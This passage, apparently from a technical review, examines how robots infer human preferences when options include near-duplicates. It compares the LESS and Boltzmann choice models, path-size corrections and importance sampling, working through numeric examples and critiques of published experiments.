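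They suggest that overlapping routes let a driver switch if an accident or a traffic jam blocks the way. The Borlänge evidence for this is fragile. A later analysis of the larger data set also gave a negative coefficient, but the estimate became positive in the version described above, which excluded trips of under two minutes because these did not reflect a real choice of route.

Hoogendoorn-Lanser and Bovy (2007), in *Modeling Overlap in Multimodal Route Choice*, studied journeys that combined trains with other transport. They found that overlap between routes made a journey less attractive if it occurred near the traveller's home or destination, and more attractive if it occurred on the main train leg. A single overlap coefficient for the whole journey would combine these opposite effects.

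An estimate of κ from real journeys may therefore mix a discount for similarity with a bonus for flexibility. The people in the grid study did not need flexibility, because they chose a complete path and nothing could block it. Someone who guides a robot arm through a cluttered kitchen might value a side with several ways through, which would be a reason to keep some of the bonus for near-duplicates.

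### The influence of routes that nobody would take

Path size also depends on which routes the modeller includes. Duncan, Watling and Connors (2020), in *Path Size Logit route choice models*, point out that real networks contain many absurdly long routes, and that these reduce the weight of any sensible route that shares a link with them. In the three-route network, suppose the modeller adds ten very long detours that all use the shared 6 km link. Even if the detours have no chance of being chosen, they lower the path size of route 2 from 0.70 to 0.45 and that of route 3 from 0.75 to 0.54. With κ at 1, this raises the probability of route 1 from 0.41 to 0.50.

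Duncan, Watling and Connors propose to count each overlapping route according to its own probability, so that a route with almost no chance of selection hardly affects the others. The probabilities and path sizes then depend on each other, so a computer has to find values that are consistent. Duncan, Rasmussen and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of local detouredness and correlation effects*, instead exclude a route if its total cost is too high or if any part of it makes too large a detour, and apply the correction only to the remaining routes. They fitted this model to GPS records on a large network and obtained statistically significant estimates, which suggests that a modeller can distinguish the effects of overlap from those of detours.

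LESS is less affected by absurd alternatives than path size, which counts shared road even when the rest of the journey is completely different. LESS compares features, and paths with nearly the same features have nearly the same reward, so a terrible path cannot greatly reduce a good path's weight unless the bandwidth is wide or the reward changes very steeply with the features.

### Shared road and shared features

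Two routes can overlap heavily but have different features, or have similar features with little overlap. For example, two drivers might follow the same road for 95% of the way before one goes through a toll gate and the other through a village. Path size treats their routes as near-duplicates, but LESS might not if it includes a feature for tolls.

The grid study includes the opposite case, in which separate routes have the same features. The left path had the same length, colour and number of turns as the three right paths. If LESS calculated its densities from those features alone, all four paths would have the same density, and LESS would predict that 23% of people go left, as the Boltzmann model does.

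The prediction of 47.5% requires a feature that distinguishes left from right, even though the participants' instructions gave them no reason to care about sides. Bobu allows this, since LESS can use features that don't affect the reward. However, the original argument for LESS was that people treat trajectories with the same reward-relevant features as the same option. If people do group the right paths together and keep the left path separate, they are using some other kind of similarity, such as where a path runs, and a robot would need to use the same kind to apply the correct discount.

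## Whether the discount makes reward inference more accurate

If people discount near-duplicates, a robot that does the same will predict their choices better. It may not infer their preferences better, because inference with Bayes' rule uses the model differently than prediction does. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues argue that the Boltzmann model over-learns from a demonstration in a sparse region of feature space and under-learns from one in a crowded region. This is often true, but a simple version of the problem shows that it isn't always.

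### What cancels in Bayes' rule

Suppose that trajectories come in clusters, and that all the trajectories in a cluster have identical features and therefore identical rewards. Let n(c) be the number of trajectories in cluster c, and R(c) their reward with β already multiplied in. The two models give a trajectory in cluster c these probabilities:

Boltzmann: p(ξ | θ) = exp R(c) / Σ n(c′) exp R(c′)

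LESS: p(ξ | θ) = [1 / n(c)] · exp R(c) / Σ exp R(c′)

The sums run over clusters, and the rewards depend on θ.

It is tempting to argue that the Boltzmann model gives a small cluster a low probability, so a demonstration there is surprising and should change the robot's belief a lot. But Bayes' rule compares the probability of the same demonstration under different values of θ. The factor 1/n(c) is the same for all of them, so it cancels. If θ₁ and θ₂ start out equally probable, the odds of θ₁ over θ₂ after the demonstration are, in both models,

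[exp R₁(c) / exp R₂(c)] · [Z(θ₂) / Z(θ₁)]

The first bracket is also the same in both models, and only the normalisers differ, because the Boltzmann normaliser counts every trajectory while the LESS normaliser counts each cluster once. The same cancellation happens in the full LESS model, since the feature density does not depend on θ.

Suppose one path passes to the left of the laptop and three identical paths pass to the right. Someone who prefers the left gives the left path a reward of 1 and the right paths 0, and someone who prefers the right does the reverse. If the person goes left, the Boltzmann model gives odds of e × (1 + 3e) / (e + 3), or about 4.35, that they prefer the left. Under LESS, both normalisers are 1 + e, so the odds are e, or about 2.72.

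| Demonstration | Odds that the person prefers that side, Boltzmann | Odds that the person prefers that side, LESS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The left path | 4.35 | 2.72 |
| One of the right paths | 1.70 | 2.72 |

With one path on the left and three near-duplicates on the right, the Boltzmann model predicts that even someone with no preference will go right three times in four. Under this model, going left is therefore strong evidence of a preference, and going right is weak evidence. If people do not count each near-duplicate in full, the Boltzmann model learns too much from the left path and too little from the right ones. If they do, the Boltzmann odds are correct, and LESS learns too little from the left path and too much from the right ones.

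### When a sparse region causes under-learning

Now suppose there are three clusters, containing 1, 10 and 1 trajectories. Under θ₁ their rewards are 1, 1 and 0, and under θ₂ they are 0, 0 and 1. The person demonstrates the trajectory in the first cluster. The odds of θ₁ over θ₂ are 1.21 under the Boltzmann model and 1.99 under LESS. If LESS describes people accurately, the Boltzmann model learns too little from this demonstration, even though no region is sparser than the one it is in. This happens because someone with θ₁ would like the ten middle trajectories just as much, so the Boltzmann model predicts that they would probably take one of those.

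The same demonstration can even support different preferences under the two models. If the middle trajectories' reward under θ₁ is 2 instead of 1, the odds of θ₁ are 0.48 under the Boltzmann model and 1.15 under LESS.

A general formula covers all these cases. Let N(θ) be the average feature density of the trajectories that a person with weights θ would choose if LESS were correct. Then, after one demonstration,

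Boltzmann odds of θ₁ = LESS odds of θ₁ × N(θ₂) / N(θ₁)

In the example with two sides, N is 1.54 for someone who prefers the left and 2.46 for someone who prefers the right, so the Boltzmann model multiplies the odds of a left preference by 1.60. In the first example with three clusters, N is 4.80 for θ₁ and 2.91 for θ₂, so the model multiplies the odds of θ₁ by 0.61.

The demonstrated trajectory does not appear in this factor, so compared with LESS, the Boltzmann model favours the preference that would lead people to less crowded trajectories by the same amount whatever the person demonstrates. A demonstration in a sparse region causes over-learning only if the demonstration supports that preference.

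More demonstrations do not remove the error, because the factor applies again each time. Suppose people behave as LESS predicts and prefer the right, so they go right 73% of the time. A robot that uses the Boltzmann model adds 0.53 to the log odds that they prefer the right whenever someone goes right, and subtracts 1.47 whenever someone goes left. The average change is −0.01 per demonstration, so the robot very slowly becomes certain of the wrong preference. With five paths on the right instead of three, the average change is −0.17.

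The opposite mistake, using LESS when people follow the Boltzmann model, is just as serious. If people prefer the left, each demonstration changes the robot's log odds of a left preference by an average of −0.05 with three right paths and −0.30 with five. These robots consider only two possible preferences. A robot that could also vary the strength of the preference would converge on a distorted strength, as in the earlier example where extra detours reversed the inferred weight on closeness.

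### The simulated test

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues tested inference in a grid world with two objects. A simulated person moved from a start to a goal, and the robot had to learn whether the person wanted to stay close to each object or far from it. Because the person was simulated, the researchers knew the true reward, which they cannot know for real people.

"LESS is More" describes an experiment with two kinds of simulated person. One drew trajectories at random with the Boltzmann probabilities, and the other drew them with the LESS probabilities. With eight true rewards and 150 random seeds, each kind produced 1,200 sets of demonstrations. The robot inferred the reward from each set with both the Boltzmann and LESS models. The experiment recorded the probability that the robot gave to the true reward, and whether the true reward was the robot's most probable candidate.

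On both measures, each model did better on the demonstrations it had generated (p < 0.001 in every comparison). For the probability of the true reward, the interaction between the kind of person and the inference model was F(1, 1199) = 965.06, so the matching model's advantage, summed over the two kinds of person, averaged about 0.9 of its standard deviation between sets.

Part of this result was guaranteed if the robot chose among the same eight rewards and started out treating them as equally probable, because no method could then pick the true reward more often, on average, than Bayes' rule with the correct model of the person. The very small p-values mean little, since researchers can shrink them by running more simulations, and all 1,200 sets came from the same eight rewards. The experiment does show that the choice of model measurably affects accuracy in this grid world. It supports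 using LESS only if people behave as LESS predicts, and the online choice study gives moderate evidence that they do.

The matching model was not the most accurate for every reward. The example with one left path and three right paths shows how this can happen. The table gives the average probability that a robot assigns to the person's true preference after one demonstration.

| Simulated person | True preference | Boltzmann inference | LESS inference |
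| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LESS | Left | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| LESS | Right | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Boltzmann | Left | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Boltzmann | Right | 0.58 | 0.68 |

Boltzmann inference does better when the person prefers the sparse side, and LESS inference does better when the person prefers the crowded side, whichever model describes the person. Averaged over the two preferences, LESS inference gives the true reward a very slightly higher probability even for Boltzmann people, 0.585 compared with 0.581. This can happen because unjustified confidence sometimes raises the average probability of the true reward. Under a logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, the model that matches the person does better for both kinds of person. The published result for the probability of the true reward was therefore less predictable than the result for the robot's best guess. In this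 small example, the best guess is the same under both models, and the discount changes only the robot's confidence in it.

### The two illustrative sets of demonstrations

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues picked two sets of demonstrations from the simulation to show where the models differ. The first set lies in a crowded region of feature space. From it, LESS inferred the true reward with high confidence, while the Boltzmann model spread probability over several candidates, which the researchers call under-learning.

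In the second set, two trajectories passed fairly near the lower object, in a moderately crowded region. The others kept away from both objects, in a very sparse region. LESS split the probability between two explanations: the person wanted to avoid both objects, or wanted to avoid the upper one and did not care about the lower one. The Boltzmann model gave high probability to the first explanation, which was correct. The researchers attribute this to luck, arguing that the model would have given high probability to a wrong explanation if the trajectories near the lower object had been the ones in the sparse region.

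They explain the second case by saying the Boltzmann model learned much more from the sparse demonstrations and practically ignored the two crowded ones. The formula for the odds suggests a different explanation. Each demonstration contributes the same reward comparison under both models, so the Boltzmann model ignores none of them. However, the Boltzmann model adds a constant factor in favour of rewards that lead people to sparse regions, and avoiding both objects seems to be such a reward. This factor would have been the same if every demonstration had passed near the lower object.

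The two sets are also odd choices as evidence for LESS. The results the researchers cite for them suggest that the first set came from a simulated Boltzmann person and the second from a simulated LESS person. If so, the wrong model did better on each set by luck. The evidence would have justified the Boltzmann model's spread of belief in the first set and LESS's divided belief in the second. The sets show how differently the models can interpret the same movements, but not which interpretation is more accurate.

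### Whether better models of people give better rewards

The argument for LESS assumes that a more accurate model of people leads to more accurate reward inference. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines this assumption in general. It proves that when actions are continuous, for any set of demonstrations there is a possible person whose behaviour is almost exactly what the robot assumes, but whose true reward is far from the one the robot infers. The proof relies on the person's behaviour differing from the robot's model only at the exact actions in the data, which is unlikely in practice.

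Their second result is more encouraging. If the logarithm of the model's probabilities curves downward at a rate of at least c as the reward parameters change, then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence

The KL divergence measures how far the person's choice probabilities are from the model's, and is zero when they match. The Boltzmann model and LESS both meet the condition if the reward is a weighted sum of features, the weights are bounded, and no feature is redundant.

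Suppose people have no preference between one left path and three identical right paths, and choose each side half the time, as LESS predicts. With equal rewards, the Boltzmann model predicts that only a quarter of people go left, so a robot that uses it infers that the left path has an extra reward of ln 3, or 1.10. The squared error is 1.21. The KL divergence is 0.144. If the robot allows rewards for going left between −1.10 and 1.10, c is 0.09, and the theorem limits the squared error to 3.2. LESS has no error in this case.

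Hong and colleagues conclude that improving the model of the person will steadily improve the inferred reward. Their theorem shows only that a better model lowers the maximum possible error in the reward, so the actual error may not fall. Their experiments in grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, with simulated and real people, support the broader claim that small errors in the model usually cause small errors in the reward.

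A large error in the model of a person can make reward inference less accurate. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared inference using the correct model of an irrational person with inference that always assumes the Boltzmann model. In random decision problems and a simulated driving task, wrongly assuming the Boltzmann model harmed inference much more than the irrationalities themselves affected it. In one example, a short-sighted person takes a nearby reward without seeing a better one further away. The result does not show how much ignoring near-duplicates harms inference, because the short-sighted person misjudges how good the options are, whereas someone who groups near-duplicates may judge every path correctly.

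*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies what happens when a robot is wrong about which options the person had. It finds that some of these errors do far more harm than others, and that in the worst case the robot updates strongly towards the opposite of the true reward. It suggests that designers lean towards the less harmful errors when they cannot avoid error. That advice does not obviously favour either model of near-duplicates, because a robot using either one can infer the wrong preference if people follow the other.

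How well a model scores at describing behaviour may also depend on how researchers represent the movements. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) therefore evaluates models of human driving and object handovers using three kinds of features: hand-picked ones such as speed and path length, statistical summaries of human trajectories, and features learned by a neural network. It also separates how well a model reproduces behaviour from how useful the model is for teaching a robot.

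### Features that the robot does not have

People may judge similarity by a feature that the robot lacks. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues tested this case by giving their simulated people two extra features, the average horizontal and average vertical position of each trajectory. These features affected similarity but not reward, and the robot's model did not include them. The researchers generated all the demonstrations with LESS.

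LESS inference still beat Boltzmann inference on both measures (p < 0.001), but the researchers advise caution about this result. If a hidden feature made every option look different to the person, a person who followed LESS would behave almost as the Boltzmann model predicts, and Boltzmann inference might then be better. The researchers also say they cannot tell whether LESS was unaffected by the missing features or just kept some of the advantage it has whenever the demonstrations come from LESS.

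If the robot's model is missing the only feature that separates the left path from the right ones, LESS gives the same inferences as the Boltzmann model, so the discount neither helps nor hurts.

If the missing feature separates the right paths from each other, LESS discounts them too heavily. Suppose the three right paths are identical in the robot's features, but each pair has a similarity of s in the person's features, and the person likes all four paths equally. The person then goes left with odds of (1 + 2s)/3. The correct reward for going left is zero, but after many demonstrations, a robot that uses LESS infers ln((1 + 2s)/3), and a robot that uses the Boltzmann model infers ln(1 + 2s).

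| Similarity s to the person | Reward for left inferred with LESS | Reward for left inferred with Boltzmann |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 0.63 | −0.28 | 0.82 |
| 0.37 | −0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0 | −1.10 | 0 |

LESS has the smaller error when s is above about 0.37. With the Gaussian similarity function, this means that the hidden features separate the right paths by less than about 1.4 bandwidths. The estimate of s from the online choice study, 0.63, is above this threshold but very uncertain.

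Comparing whole trajectories instead of features would avoid leaving anything out, but it might treat two paths as different because of joint movements the person never noticed.

### Asking people which movements are similar

Another option is to learn the features from people's judgements of similarity. In *SIRL: Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) show a person three trajectories and ask which two are most alike. They use the answers to train a neural network that turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers, the learned features φ(ξ), so that similar trajectories get similar numbers.

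For each answer, let P and Q be the two trajectories that the person picked, and N the one left over. With d for the squared distance between two trajectories' learned features, training minimises

max(d(P, Q) − d(P, N) + α, 0) + max(d(Q, P) − d(Q, N) + α, 0)

where α is a margin. The loss is zero only if N is further from both P and Q than they are from each other, by at least α. For instance, let α be 1, and suppose the squared distances are 1 between P and Q, 4 between P and N, and 1.5 between Q and N. The first term is zero but the second is 0.5, so training pushes Q away from N and towards P.

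Bobu, Liu and colleagues tested the method with simulated people, in a grid world and on a simulated seven-jointed arm. Each arm trajectory consisted of 2,037 numbers, and the simulated people judged similarity by four features, including distance from the table and whether the hand was upright. With 1,000 answers, the learned features predicted the true ones better than features learned without human input or from people's preferences, and they led to more accurate predictions of new preferences. With only 100 answers, the basic method predicted preferences for the arm no better than chance.

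The researchers then asked ten people for 100 similarity judgements and 100 preferences each, using two features, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. The learned features predicted the true ones about twice as well as a randomly initialised network did. Predictions of people's preferences also improved (p = 0.02), even for people whose similarity judgements the researchers had left out of training (p = 0.04). The gain was much smaller than in simulation. Some participants found it hard to weigh the two features against each other, and some judged similarity differently depending on the camera angle.

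These results make it plausible that a robot can learn which differences between movements people notice. For LESS, people's judgements of which paths are most alike could help with the scaling problem, since they show how a change in distance from the laptop compares with a change in distance from the table. They do not determine the bandwidth, because someone who says that two of three paths are the most alike has not said whether those two count as one option. The loss does not determine the bandwidth either, because a loss of zero stays zero when all the learned distances double.

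The method might also remove a feature that LESS needs. It is designed to keep what matters for people's preferences and drop other differences, and in the researchers' example, two movements count as similar although they look different. If participants judge paths only by their distance from the table and laptop, mirror-image paths on the left and right will have similar learned features. LESS would then lack the distinction between sides that it needed to predict choices in the online study. Participants free to use their own idea of similarity might well group paths by side, but the researchers had told these ten people which two features to consider.

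LESS also assumes that the similarity of two trajectories stays the same regardless of the other options. Psychologists have evidence against this for other kinds of objects. *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* reports surveys in which people chose the food most similar to a target food. The odds of choosing one food over another changed with the other foods offered, and they changed nearly as much in random questions as in questions designed to produce the effect. The respondents seemed to judge alike, so differences between them probably do not explain the result. If people judge movements the same way, the third trajectory in each question could influence the features the robot learns.

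### Whether anyone has combined the two methods

Bobu's thesis covers learned similarity in chapter 6 and LESS in chapter 9. It presents LESS as a way to interpret people's choices through features that match their own view of the task, and mentions that people may group paths around an obstacle by whether they pass on the left or the right. But its experiments with LESS use features that the researchers specified by hand. No published experiment appears to have used people's similarity judgements to set the densities in LESS.

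One obstacle is that *SIRL* learns rewards from choices between two trajectories, where the discount has no effect. If the choice set contains only those two, each has a density of 1 + s, so the densities cancel and LESS gives the same probabilities as the Boltzmann model. The discount matters with three or more options, as in rankings, or with demonstrations, where the person could have made many other movements.

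*Improving through Interaction* (2026) comes closer to a setting where the two methods could be combined. Its robot learns preferences from people's rankings of several movements and can describe those movements with learned features. The paper still uses the Boltzmann formula without a discount, so near-duplicates in a ranking count in full.

Near-duplicates in the data can also distort learning from paired comparisons. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) shows that, with the standard method of training language models on human preferences, adding near-copies of some answers can change the learned rewards. Its remedy gives less weight in training to answers that resemble many others. Like LESS, it discounts by similarity, but it leaves the model of how people choose between two answers unchanged.

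## Whether the discount makes inference steadier on a real robot arm

A robot estimates the normaliser from a sample of trajectories, so an unlucky sample can change what it infers. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues suspected that this would affect the Boltzmann model more than LESS, because the Boltzmann normaliser depends heavily on which regions of feature space the sample fills. They tested this on people's demonstrations with a robot arm.

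### The arm study

The researchers recruited 12 people aged 18 to 30 from their campus to guide a seven-jointed JACO arm by hand. The motors supported the arm's weight, and everyone practised before giving demonstrations. Each of the three tasks involved carrying a coffee mug from a start to a goal:

- In the table task, participants kept the mug close to the table, so that it would not break if it slipped.
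- In the laptop task, they kept it away from a laptop.
- In the human task, they kept it away from their own body.

The robot's reward for each task had three features: the distance named in the instructions, one of the other two distances, and efficiency. The robot used both models to infer θ from each person's demonstration, computing the normaliser from samples of 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 trajectories. The researchers drew ten samples of each size, so each demonstration produced ten posteriors (updated beliefs about θ) for each model and sample size. A steady model's ten posteriors should be nearly the same.

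### Measuring disagreement between posteriors

The researchers measured disagreement by adding up the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences over all ordered pairs of the ten posteriors:

KLAggregate = Σ Σ Σ P(θ) ln [P(θ) / Q(θ)]

The two outer sums run over the posteriors P and Q, and the inner sum runs over the candidate values of θ. A lower total means the model is steadier.

Suppose a robot assigns equal prior probability to a person preferring left or right paths. Someone who prefers the left gives every left path a reward of 1 and every right path 0, and someone who prefers the right does the reverse. The person goes left. The robot computes its normaliser from ten sampled paths, and paths on the same side have identical features. The table shows the probability the robot then assigns to a left preference.

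| Sampled paths | Boltzmann | LESS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 left, 7 right | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 7 left, 3 right | 0.65 | 0.73 |

The divergence between the two Boltzmann posteriors is 0.052 in one direction and 0.058 in the other. If five of the ten samples had the first split and five had the second, there would be 25 pairs with different splits, and their divergences in both directions would total 2.7. The total for LESS would be zero, because it gives each side the same total weight however many sampled paths are on it. The scale of the laptop chart in Bobu's thesis runs from 0 to 3, so the totals in the real study were of a similar size.

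### Results with one demonstration at a time

In the laptop task, LESS was significantly steadier with samples of 10, 30 and 100 trajectories (p < 0.001 for each). The researchers found no difference with 300 or 1,000. LESS was also steadier in the table task, where the overall effect of the model was significant. In the human task, the models differed significantly only with 1,000 trajectories, and the paper does not report which was steadier. The researchers suggest that demonstrations of this task were more ambiguous, which might explain why the models did not differ with small samples but not why they differed with 1,000 trajectories.

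Ordinary sampling error would produce the laptop pattern. Suppose left and right paths are equally common. About a third of samples of ten will then split 7 to 3 or more unevenly, and a 7 to 3 split moves the Boltzmann posterior in the example to 0.65 or 0.80. In samples of 1,000, a split of 516 to 484 or more uneven is about as common, but 516 to 484 moves the posterior only to 0.725 or 0.737. A large sample therefore leaves little sampling error for LESS to remove. The earlier study by Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues used 1,500 trajectories for a similar task, more than the sample sizes at which LESS helped.

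The 12 participants also provide less evidence about steadiness than their number suggests. With β multiplied into the rewards, the log odds of θ₁ over θ₂ after a demonstration ξ are

R₁(ξ) − R₂(ξ) + ln Z(θ₂) − ln Z(θ₁)

The sample affects only the two normalisers. If everyone's demonstrations were paired with the same ten samples, as the paper's description suggests, an unlucky sample would shift everyone's log odds by the same amount. The small p-values would then show that the pattern held across people, but not that it would hold for ten new samples.

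### Why steadiness is not accuracy

A robot that ignored every demonstration would have a perfect score, because its posterior would never change. Lowering β is a less extreme way to improve the score. In the example with ten sampled paths, halving β reduces the Boltzmann total from 2.7 to 0.9, but only because the robot learns less from each demonstration.

A steady posterior can also be wrong. Suppose the arm has three times as many paths on the right as on the left, and people follow the Boltzmann model. After seeing someone go left, the robot should assign a probability of 0.81 to a left preference. LESS would assign 0.73 with every sample, so it would be steady but underconfident. If people follow LESS instead, 0.73 is correct, but the steadiness score is the same in both cases.

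The researchers could not check accuracy directly because they did not know any participant's true reward. The instructions could have provided a partial check. Participants in the laptop task were trying to keep the mug away from the laptop, so a good model should usually have inferred that preference. The paper does not report how often either model did.

The paper's example from the table task suggests that the practical difference may sometimes be small. It shows the posteriors from one demonstration and two different samples of 100 trajectories. The most probable θ was the same under both models, but the Boltzmann model's confidence in it varied more between the samples. A robot that planned with only its best guess would have moved the same way with either model. The variation in confidence would matter more for a robot that asks for help when it is unsure.

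### The reversal with all demonstrations pooled

The researchers then combined all 12 people's demonstrations of each task, as a designer might do to learn what the average user wants. This time the Boltzmann model was steadier than LESS. In the laptop task, the difference was clearest at the smallest sample size, and each model's disagreement approached zero as the samples grew.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues attribute the reversal to demonstrations in sparse regions of feature space. With only one demonstration, a new sample can fall in a sparse region instead of a crowded one, which changes how much the Boltzmann model learns from it. With 12 demonstrations, at least one is likely to be in a sparse region. They argue that such demonstrations dominate Boltzmann inference, which makes its posteriors consistent as long as they all support the same reward.

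The example with ten sampled paths supports part of this explanation. After a move to the left, the inferred probability of a left preference was 0.80 when the sample contained few left paths but only 0.65 when it contained many, because the Boltzmann normalisers depend on how many sampled paths are on each side. But the explanation also requires the demonstrations in sparse regions to support the same reward in every sample, and the paper does not report whether they did.

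Another possible explanation is that the steadiness score makes confident models look steadier when there is a lot of data. The robot adds up the log odds from all the demonstrations, so an error in the normalisers counts 12 times. But the evidence adds up too, and once one hypothesis has nearly all the probability, even large changes in the log odds barely change the probabilities.

For example, a cautious model's average log odds per demonstration in favour of θ₁ might be 0.4 on one sample and 0.6 on another, while a confident model's might be 0.8 and 1.2. The confident model's log odds vary twice as much between samples. The table shows the divergence between each model's two posteriors, summed over both directions.

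| Demonstrations | Cautious model | Confident model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.031 |
| 12 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |

The cautious model is steadier with one demonstration, but the confident model is steadier with 12. With 12, the confident model gives θ₁ a probability above 0.9999 with either sample. If all its log odds had the opposite sign, it would give the wrong reward an equally high probability and have the same steadiness score.

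The published chart fits this explanation. It plots the logarithm of the total divergence on a scale that goes down to −20, or about two billionths. Totals that small are easy to get when all ten posteriors are almost certain of the same θ. The paper does not report the pooled posteriors, so whether the Boltzmann model was the more confident one is unknown.

The researchers say they do not know whether the less steady results from LESS were also less accurate. They do not rule out that the Boltzmann model is preferable when a robot has enough varied demonstrations.

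### Correcting for how the robot samples

LESS's steadier results with single demonstrations may come entirely from how it handles sampled paths, rather than from how people choose. If the arm in the example with ten sampled paths has equally many paths on each side, the Boltzmann model and LESS agree completely about how people behave, and with the full set of paths both would give a left preference a probability of 0.73. LESS is still steadier with small samples because it corrects for uneven draws.

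Statisticians have a standard way to correct for a sampler that draws some trajectories more often than others. The method, importance sampling, multiplies and divides the integrand by q(ξ), the probability density with which the sampler draws ξ:

Z(θ) = ∫ exp(R(ξ)) dξ = ∫ q(ξ) [exp(R(ξ)) / q(ξ)] dξ

The right-hand side is an average over the sampler's own draws, so the robot can estimate it from M sampled trajectories:

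Z(θ) ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(R(ξⱼ)) / q(ξⱼ)

If the sampler draws one trajectory three times as often as another, each draw of the first counts a third as much. LESS uses a sum of the same form:

Σ exp(R(ξⱼ)) / D(ξⱼ)

The robot computes the feature density D(ξⱼ) from the sample itself, so the density is high both where many similar trajectories exist and where the sampler draws too often. Dividing by the density corrects for both effects, whereas importance sampling corrects only for the sampler's uneven draws.

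Suppose a sample contains 10 left paths and 30 right paths, all equally good, and paths on the same side have identical features. The imbalance could arise because the sampler favours the right or because more paths exist there. The table shows the predicted probability of going left in each case.

| Paths that exist | How the sampler draws | Boltzmann, unweighted | Boltzmann, importance-weighted | LESS |
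| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 left, 100 right | Each right path three times as often as each left path | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 left, 300 right | All paths equally often | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

In the first case, LESS only corrects for a bad sample of trajectories, and a Boltzmann model with the right importance weights does the same. The two models describe people differently only in the second case. The arm study cannot show which case applies, because the paper does not describe how the researchers drew the trajectories and mentions no importance weights for the Boltzmann model.

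### What importance weights do in practice

In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) used importance sampling to learn rewards for a real arm. Some earlier methods had left out the importance weights, so Finn and colleagues tested the effect of omitting them. They used known distributions to generate 40 demonstrations of a simulated point moving to a target, then tried to recover those distributions. Without the weights, the method got the average movement about right but greatly overestimated how much the movements varied. A Boltzmann model without weights is therefore a weak baseline for LESS if the sampler is uneven.

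The choice of sampler also affects the estimate. The best sampler for a given reward draws trajectories in proportion to exp(R(ξ)), because every term in the estimate then equals Z(θ) exactly. The reward is unknown in advance, so Finn and colleagues repeatedly update the sampler towards movements that score highly under the current reward estimate. With this method, a robot placed a plate in a dish rack in every trial, while an earlier method that did not adapt its sampler never succeeded. The arm study's problem was harder in one respect, because it used the same sample to compare many values of θ, and no sampler can be ideal for all of them.

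With very small samples, the estimated normaliser can also be far too small if the demonstration is much better than every sampled trajectory. For example, if ten unweighted samples each earn a reward 5 lower than the demonstration, the formula gives the demonstration a "probability" of about 15. Finn and colleagues found that training with small batches often broke down in this way, and they fixed it by adding demonstrations to the sample. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) describes a version of this fix that weights the combined sample using the average of the demonstrations' density and the sampler's. The paper on LESS does not say whether its samples included the demonstration.

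Importance sampling with the exact density q removes a sampler's bias, but not the chance imbalances in a particular sample. If the sampler is equally likely to draw left and right paths but happens to draw three left and seven right, the exact weights are all equal and the uneven split remains. Using a density estimated from the sample can reduce this imbalance, because the estimate is higher where the sample happens to contain too many paths, and dividing by it gives those paths less weight. Delyon and Portier (2014) prove in *Integral approximation by kernel smoothing* that dividing by an estimated density can give a more accurate integral than dividing by the true one. Their estimator gives isolated points more weight, as LESS does.

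Their theorem does not fully cover the arm study, which used three features. It requires the density to be smooth, and the requirement gets stricter with more dimensions. With a Gaussian similarity function like the one in LESS, the basic version works for one feature, and a version with an extra correction works for up to two. The same cancellation can still help with three features, but the theorem does not guarantee how much.

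### Separating the two explanations

A better baseline would be a Boltzmann model with the same protection against uneven samples. Researchers could first draw one very large sample, correct it with importance weights, and use it to estimate F(φ), the density of trajectories that really exist near features φ. For each small sample, they would then compute the normaliser as

Σ exp(R(ξⱼ)) F(φ(ξⱼ)) / D(ξⱼ)

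Dividing by D corrects for chance unevenness in the small sample, and multiplying by F restores the effect of the real crowding, which the Boltzmann model counts. In the case with 100 left paths and 300 right ones, the model with both factors would predict a left choice with probability 0.25 however the small sample split, as long as it contained both sides. Under the same condition, LESS would predict 0.50 regardless of the split.

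The researchers could run this model, the unweighted and importance-weighted Boltzmann models, and LESS on the same demonstrations and samples. If the corrected Boltzmann model were as steady as LESS, the gain in the arm study would have come from better sampling. If LESS were still steadier, its different reference measure might be easier to estimate. That would be a practical advantage, but not evidence about people.

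Even if LESS only improves sampling, it is convenient because it needs only the features of the sampled trajectories. It can therefore be used with samplers that have no simple formula for q, such as the one Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues used, which finds good paths for random reward weights. However, a designer who adopts LESS to fix a sampler risks also adopting its assumption that people discount similar paths.

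### How newer systems handle the normaliser

Recent work mostly keeps the Boltzmann model. The robotics text *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents the exponential formula with an unweighted integral over all trajectories.

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a robot can learn from spoken or written instructions which parts of a scene to ignore. Its method needed up to 4.7 times less data than an earlier method that also used language. The task is very like the one from 2020, with an arm carrying a mug near a table, a laptop and a person. The paper estimates the Boltzmann normaliser with importance sampling and does not discount similar trajectories. It generates 1,000 simulated trajectories by adding smooth random noise to the shortest paths between different starts and goals, so they crowd around those paths. This would be a good setting for comparing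 importance weights with LESS, but the paper does not make that comparison.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* gives each feature in the Boltzmann model its own rationality coefficient instead of discounting similar trajectories. Someone carrying a mug may control its tilt carefully but give little attention to its distance from the laptop. With separate coefficients, the model can treat the varying distances as carelessness rather than indifference.

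Other researchers replace the normaliser with something easier to compute. In *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025) start from the importance-sampled estimate. This estimate contains the logarithm of a sum, which makes it hard to update the reward after each new demonstration, so they minimise an upper bound that is a plain sum. Their method outperformed several leading alternatives on simulated benchmark tasks.

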